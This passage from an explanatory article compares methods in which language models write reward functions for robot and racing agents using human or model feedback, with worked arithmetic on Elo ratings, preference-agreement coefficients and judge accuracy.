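Twenty students who had no part in the research then compared videos of the final humanoid and one of Eureka's original best humanoids. Fifteen preferred the humanoid trained with comments, although it ran at 5.58 metres per second, 26% slower than the other. If people had no preference, it would get 15 or more votes 2% of the time. But everyone saw the same pair of videos, as in the vote on ICPL's jumping humanoid, and the losing humanoid came from a search for speed alone. The vote is therefore good evidence that speed is a poor measure of how people want a humanoid to run, but it doesn't show whether comments work better than picks.

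Comments might work better than choices among candidates. From the comment "duck walk", the model can learn that the torso is too low, whereas an ICPL volunteer who dislikes the duck walk has to rely on one of the other five humanoids standing up straight. The comments also took five training runs, compared with ICPL's 30.

But the model has to turn each comment into code, and it can get this wrong. After the first comment, it wrote a penalty for having both feet off the ground, which counts how many of two entries in the observation list are exactly zero. Going by the observation code that Ma and colleagues print, those entries (54 and 55, counting from 0) are the forces at the first two joints, and the foot readings are entries 75 to 86. A joint force is hardly ever exactly zero, so the penalty did practically nothing, and two rounds later the humanoid was hopping. The reward for "alternating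 leg movements" is flawed in a different way, because it equals the gap between two joint positions, so holding the joints apart earns as much as swinging them back and forth.

The gait improved anyway, mostly because someone was watching and could complain again. In the fourth comment, that person points out that the model had removed a penalty it added earlier, which they could only have known from the code or the model's explanation of it. ICPL's volunteers don't see the code or the explanation.

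People can also write a first draft of the reward function. Ma and colleagues gave Eureka some human-written reward functions as its starting point, and on every task they selected for this test, the result was better than both the human's version and the one Eureka produced without it. They suggest that designers usually know which variables matter but are less good at combining them. In one task, a robot hand has to throw an object to another hand. Training with the human-written reward function gave a success rate of 33%, and training with Eureka's revision gave 64%. In the one edit they print for this task, the model changed the reward from $e^{-10d-0.2\theta}$ to $e^{-12.5d-0.1\theta}$, where $d$ is the object's distance from its target and $\theta$ is the error in its rotation. According to the model's output, the edit was meant to make the reward more sensitive to rotation, but it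 halved the weight on $\theta$. Asking people which variables matter seems sensible, as long as somebody checks the weights the model gives them.

### Ten judges and a rating

REvolve, the system of Hazra and colleagues, requires much more human feedback. Ten evaluators each compare 20 pairs of videos per generation. Over seven generations that is $10 \times 20 \times 7 = 1{,}400$ comparisons, about 29 times the 49 in an ICPL run. The videos last 30 to 40 seconds, so playing both videos of every pair one after the other takes about 27 hours. Evaluators can call a tie. They can also tick boxes for what they liked about the behaviour and what needs work, and a script turns the ticks into sentences for GPT-4.

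REvolve turns the comparisons into numbers with the Elo system, which chess players use for their ratings. Every reward function starts at 1500. When $A$ meets $B$, the expected result for $A$ depends on the gap between their ratings $\sigma_A$ and $\sigma_B$:

$$E_A = \frac{1}{1+10^{(\sigma_B-\sigma_A)/400}}.$$

After the evaluator answers, $A$'s rating changes by $32\,(f - E_A)$, where $f$ is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss.

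Suppose a humanoid rated 1500 meets one rated 1600. Its expected result is 0.36. If it wins, it gains $32 \times 0.64 = 20.5$ points, and the favourite loses the same number. If it loses, it drops 11.5 points, a smaller change because it was expected to do worse than the favourite. If it ties, it gains 4.5. Elo ratings use the Bradley-Terry model in different units, with 174 Elo points equal to a difference of 1 in total reward.

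The evaluators also compare videos from different generations, whereas ICPL compares its round winners with each other only at the end of a run. If a new reward function is worse than an old one, it loses points when the evaluators compare the two.

The ratings depend slightly on the order of the answers. If two new reward functions win one comparison each, the one that won last ends up 3 points ahead. The ratings also average over evaluators, which can hide disagreement. If five evaluators always prefer the fast humanoid and the other five the graceful one, the two end up with about the same rating, just as if all ten had been indifferent. The ticked boxes might still reveal the disagreement.

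REvolve also keeps more candidates than ICPL, which builds each round on a single winner. REvolve maintains a population of reward functions in 13 groups, and a new function joins a group if its rating is at least the group's average. To write a new function, GPT-4 either changes one component of an existing one or combines components from two, and higher-rated functions are more likely to be used. ICPL would probably drop a reward function that produced a slow humanoid with a graceful stride. REvolve can keep it, and GPT-4 may later combine its posture terms with the speed terms of a function that produced a faster humanoid.

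| Method | Policies trained per run | What people contribute | What the next round builds on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eureka | 80 | Nothing | The highest-scoring reward function and its trace |
| Eureka with comments | 5 | 4 written comments | The latest reward function and the comment on it |
| ICPL | 30 | 11 numbers | The best and worst reward functions, and a history of winners |
| REvolve | 112 | 1,400 comparisons, with ticked boxes | A population of reward functions with ratings and comments |

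For the final test, Hazra and colleagues recruited new evaluators, who compared the best policy from each method. They ran both REvolve and Eureka in two versions. One used human feedback and the other used a hand-written score with automatic statistics. These are the resulting Elo ratings:

| Method | Driving | Humanoid | Robot hand opening a door |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human driver | 1586 | – | – |
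| REvolve, human feedback | 1575 | 1586 | 1594 |
| REvolve, automatic feedback | 1529 | 1514 | 1524 |
| Eureka, human feedback | 1499 | 1557 | 1522 |
| Eureka, automatic feedback | 1411 | 1434 | 1443 |
| Expert's reward function | 1397 | 1407 | 1415 |

Eureka and REvolve each have a version with automatic feedback and a version with human feedback, so one can estimate the effects of human feedback and evolutionary search separately. Switching from automatic to human feedback adds 80 points on average, and switching from Eureka to REvolve adds 76. With either gap, evaluators would prefer the better policy in about 61% of comparisons. Human feedback therefore helped about as much as evolutionary search, and using both gives roughly the sum of the two gains.

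The individual gaps are less reliable. On the humanoid task, REvolve leads the human-feedback version of Eureka by 29 points, but a single win puts two equally rated policies 32 points apart. Hazra and colleagues repeated each search only twice, because one generation of driving agents took about 50 hours on 16 graphics processors. The versions with human feedback received both comparisons and ticked boxes, so it isn't clear which helped.

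REvolve may not need so many comparisons. Its scores levelled off by the fifth generation, so the last 400 comparisons probably changed little. Without them, it would still use 1,000, about 20 times the 49 in an ICPL run. No published result shows how well REvolve would do with only 49.

### Testing a reward function before training

All of these methods train a policy on every candidate, which accounts for most of their running time. Training on every candidate may not be necessary, because a person's preference between two videos still holds when the reward function changes. If the person preferred run A to run B in round one, a new candidate in round four should give A the higher reward. A program that has stored what happened in both runs can check this quickly, without training a policy.

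Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, use this idea to train racing agents for a video game. (Michel Ma, who led this work, is not the Ma of Eureka.) They measure the fit between a candidate and the stored answers with the trajectory alignment coefficient, which Calarina Muslimani and colleagues proposed in 2025 for people who design reward functions. If a candidate agrees with $P$ of $n$ stored preferences, its coefficient is

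$$\sigma = \frac{2P-n}{n}.$$

It is 1 for a candidate that agrees with every answer, −1 for one that contradicts every answer, and 0 on average for one that assigns rewards at random.

Suppose we have stored three runs of a humanoid. Run A is a steady run with an average speed of 4, an uprightness of 0.9 and an effort of 3. Run B is a stooped lunge with a speed of 5, an uprightness of 0.2 and an effort of 5. Run C is an upright shuffle with a speed of 1, an uprightness of 1 and an effort of 1. A person preferred A to B, A to C, and B to C. Three candidate reward functions would give these runs the following average rewards:

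| Candidate | Run A | Run B | Run C | Preferences it agrees with | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 4 | 5 | 1 | 2 of 3 | 0.33 |
| Speed + 2 × uprightness | 5.8 | 5.4 | 3.0 | 3 of 3 | 1 |
| − Effort | −3 | −5 | −1 | 1 of 3 | −0.33 |

We would train a policy only on the middle candidate and save the time for the other two.

With only ten answers, a bad candidate can easily rank first among ten by luck. If a candidate assigns rewards at random and the pairs are independent, its coefficient varies around 0 with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ answers, which is 0.32 with ten answers and 0.1 with 100.

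The Gran Turismo team had this problem. In each of four rounds, their system generates ten reward functions and trains agents on the five with the highest coefficients. Each round adds ten preferences, so this filter has none to use in round one and only 30 in round four. The team tested how well the coefficient predicts which of two agents will be preferred after training, and it was clearly better than guessing only with about 100 preferences. They concluded that the filter had probably not helped much. Even this test may overstate the coefficient's accuracy, because the preferences used to compute each coefficient were also among the 400 used to test it. In ICPL, a volunteer's best and worst picks settle nine pairs per round, so reaching 100 preferences would take 12 rounds.

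If the filter worked, dropping five candidates would save about ten days of machine time per round. Training a finished racing agent takes about ten days on one A100 processor and a dozen PlayStations, and the system trains each candidate for a fifth of that time.

Even with more answers, the check can reject good reward functions. A robot that gets −1 per step until it reaches a door will learn to go straight there, but this reward function gives the same average to every run that stops short of the door, so it can't match anyone's preference between two such runs. The check also can't find errors too small to affect the ranking. Correcting the reversed penalties in the ICPL volunteer's humanoid program would almost always leave the program's coefficient the same.

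The most serious weakness is that the stored runs show only past behaviour, while training searches for new behaviour that earns more reward. Suppose no stored humanoid has ever hopped backwards. A reward function that would train a humanoid to do so can still rank all the stored runs correctly and pass with a coefficient of 1. So the check can rule out some bad candidates with little effort, but someone still has to watch what a system learns from the remaining ones.

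*CoRe* (Ni, Lu and Cai, 2026) relies on the check much more heavily. Its system searches for a better reward function five times during training, with four candidates each time, and adopts the one that predicts the largest share of stored preferences. When there are no ties, that share, $F$, is equivalent to the coefficient, since $\sigma = 2F - 1$. Because the check replaces separate training runs, the system can evaluate 20 candidates while training one policy.

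They argue for using preferences with the example of a robot arm that has to hammer in a nail. A language model writes a reward function with one term for the hammering action and another for the nail's position. If the system chooses the weights by task completion, it favours a high weight on the nail's position, and the robot may learn to hit the nail with the hammer's handle. Choosing by preferences between runs can select the candidate that rewards proper hammering, even if the nail goes in more slowly.

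CoRe also addresses one of the main limits of choosing among programs, which is that the right term may be missing from all of them. It adds a second reward, which a neural network learns from the same preferences and from images of the scene. Each reward ranges from −0.5 to 0.5, and the agent gets their sum. Suppose the program gives 0.4 for a strike with the handle and 0.3 for one with the head, because the handle moves the nail faster. If the network gives −0.2 and 0.2, the totals are 0.2 and 0.5, and the robot learns to use the head. The drawback is that an engineer can read the program but not the network, and the network may determine which strike the robot learns.

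The images also limit what the network can learn. In the robot-arm tasks, Ni and colleagues made the arm transparent and pointed the camera at the objects, to focus every method they compared on the objects. This may well make learning easier, but the network can then learn to prefer smoother or more natural arm movements only through their effect on the objects.

On the hammer task, CoRe learned faster than the baseline that Ni and colleagues call human performance, and it finished at or above that level. They measured performance by success rate, but they also argue that striking with the handle can be the best way to complete the task, so we can't tell from a high success rate whether the robot used the head. The preferences also came from a model, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, not from people.

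### Letting a model choose

The Gran Turismo system also uses a model as the judge. After each round, GPT-4.1 compares all ten pairs among the five new agents, using video of each agent and a record of the car's movements. The Bradley-Terry model turns the ten comparisons into a ranking, and the top agent's reward function goes into the next prompt.

To find out how good these choices are, Ma, Subramanian and colleagues had ten people who knew the game judge pairs of agents from the experiments, using only the videos. At least two people judged each pair. Everyone worked from the same instruction, to win races while following the rules and being a good sport.

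| Judge | Agreement with people |
|---|---|
| Another person | 78.5% |
| Model with video and movement data | 74.1% |
| Model with movement data only | 71.5% |
| Model with video only | 63.0% |

Guessing would give 50%, so the model with all its data is not far behind a person. A model could in principle score above 78.5%, which the Gran Turismo paper treats as an upper bound. Suppose each pair has a right answer and everybody makes mistakes independently. Two people who are each right with probability $p$ agree with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$, which equals 0.785 when $p$ is 0.88. A perfect judge would then agree with individual people 88% of the time. On the same assumptions, the model is right in 82% of pairs with all its data and in 67% with video alone.

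The gap between those two figures matters for tasks like those in ICPL. Data on the car's movements can show most of what matters in a race, such as lap times, collisions and driving off the track. For a humanoid that should jump like a person, nobody knows which numbers to look at, which is why people are shown a video. A model judging that task would also have to rely mostly on video, the kind of input from which this one did worst. Newer models are probably better at reading video, but researchers would need to measure their agreement with people again for each kind of task.

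A model that answers within minutes would shorten an ICPL humanoid run to less than a day. It could also compare all 15 pairs of the six videos, which would give a full ranking. In Gran Turismo, each candidate trains for about two days, so waiting for a person's answer would add little time. The benefit there was that the team got 400 comparisons without asking anyone to watch the races.

What is lost is the information about the particular person. Write $W$ for what someone wants, $T$ for the task description they wrote, and $J$ for all the judgements the model makes. If the person's wishes reach the model only through the description, then

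$$I(W;J) \le I(W;T),$$

where $I$ is the amount of information, in bits, that one thing provides about another. A million judgements can't contain more about the person's wishes than the description did. The coach and the animator from the earlier example would both ask for a humanoid that runs as fast as possible. A model judge has no way to tell them apart, so it would give them the same robot, whereas their own picks could eventually differ.

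The judgements can still improve the result. A model may be able to identify good sportsmanship but fail to write a reward function that produces it, and comparing trained agents helps correct this. That may be enough for someone who wants what most people want. The Gran Turismo system also produced agents that race in reverse and agents that drift as much as possible, each in a single run, though these unusual goals are easy to state in a sentence.

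The team's main experiment gives some idea of what a person adds. In the full system, the model picks the best agent of each round, and a person then writes a comment on it for the next prompt. The researchers compared this with two other versions, one with a single candidate per round and a human comment, and one in which a model writes the comments too. They ran each version ten times. The table shows how many final agents kept their collisions and time off the track within limits set by GT Sophy, the game's expert-designed racing agent, and how many finished in a better average position than GT Sophy.

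| Version | Within the limits | Better than GT Sophy |
|---|---|---|
| Model picks, person comments | 10 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| One candidate, person comments | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Model picks, model comments | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

The human comments made a clear difference. If it didn't matter who wrote the comments, all ten agents in the first row would be among the 13 acceptable ones in the first and last rows only about once in 650 times. The benefit of the model's picks is much less certain, because the two failures in the first two rows would both fall in the second row 24% of the time by chance. One of the researchers wrote all the comments, so an ordinary player might not do as well. But the result suggests that a person with only a few minutes per round should describe what is wrong with one agent and leave the ranking to a model.

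In Lee and colleagues' Reward Design Agent, GPT-5 does both jobs. It divides an instruction into steps, watches several runs of each policy, scores every step and describes what went wrong. In one task, a humanoid had to push a package with both hands, but it leaned on the package with its torso. GPT-5 detected this and rewrote the reward for moving the package, multiplying it by the lower of the two hands' contact values. With contact of 0.8 on the left and 0 on the right, the humanoid now gets no reward for moving the package. This repair is much more precise than one could expect from feedback that only labeled the behavior "bad".

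On four humanoid tasks, the Reward Design Agent scored 0.70 for following the instruction, compared with 0.47 for Eureka, although Eureka completed the tasks more often (52% against 42%). Lee and colleagues also added the parts of their system to Eureka one by one on two tasks, and the video analysis raised the score for following instructions from 0.35 to 0.82. Together with the results from written comments, this suggests that descriptions of what went wrong help a reward-writing model a great deal, whoever writes them.

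However, the score for following instructions also comes from a model, GPT-4.1, which rated five videos of each policy on a five-point scale. GPT-4.1 comes from the same company as GPT-5 and may miss the same things, in which case the system could improve its score without getting any closer to what people want. It also agreed with people on only 63% of Gran Turismo pairs when given only video. Pushing a package with both hands is probably easier to recognise than good racing, and a rise from 0.35 to 0.82 is too large to be an accident. But somebody would have to show people the videos to find out whether they see the same improvement.
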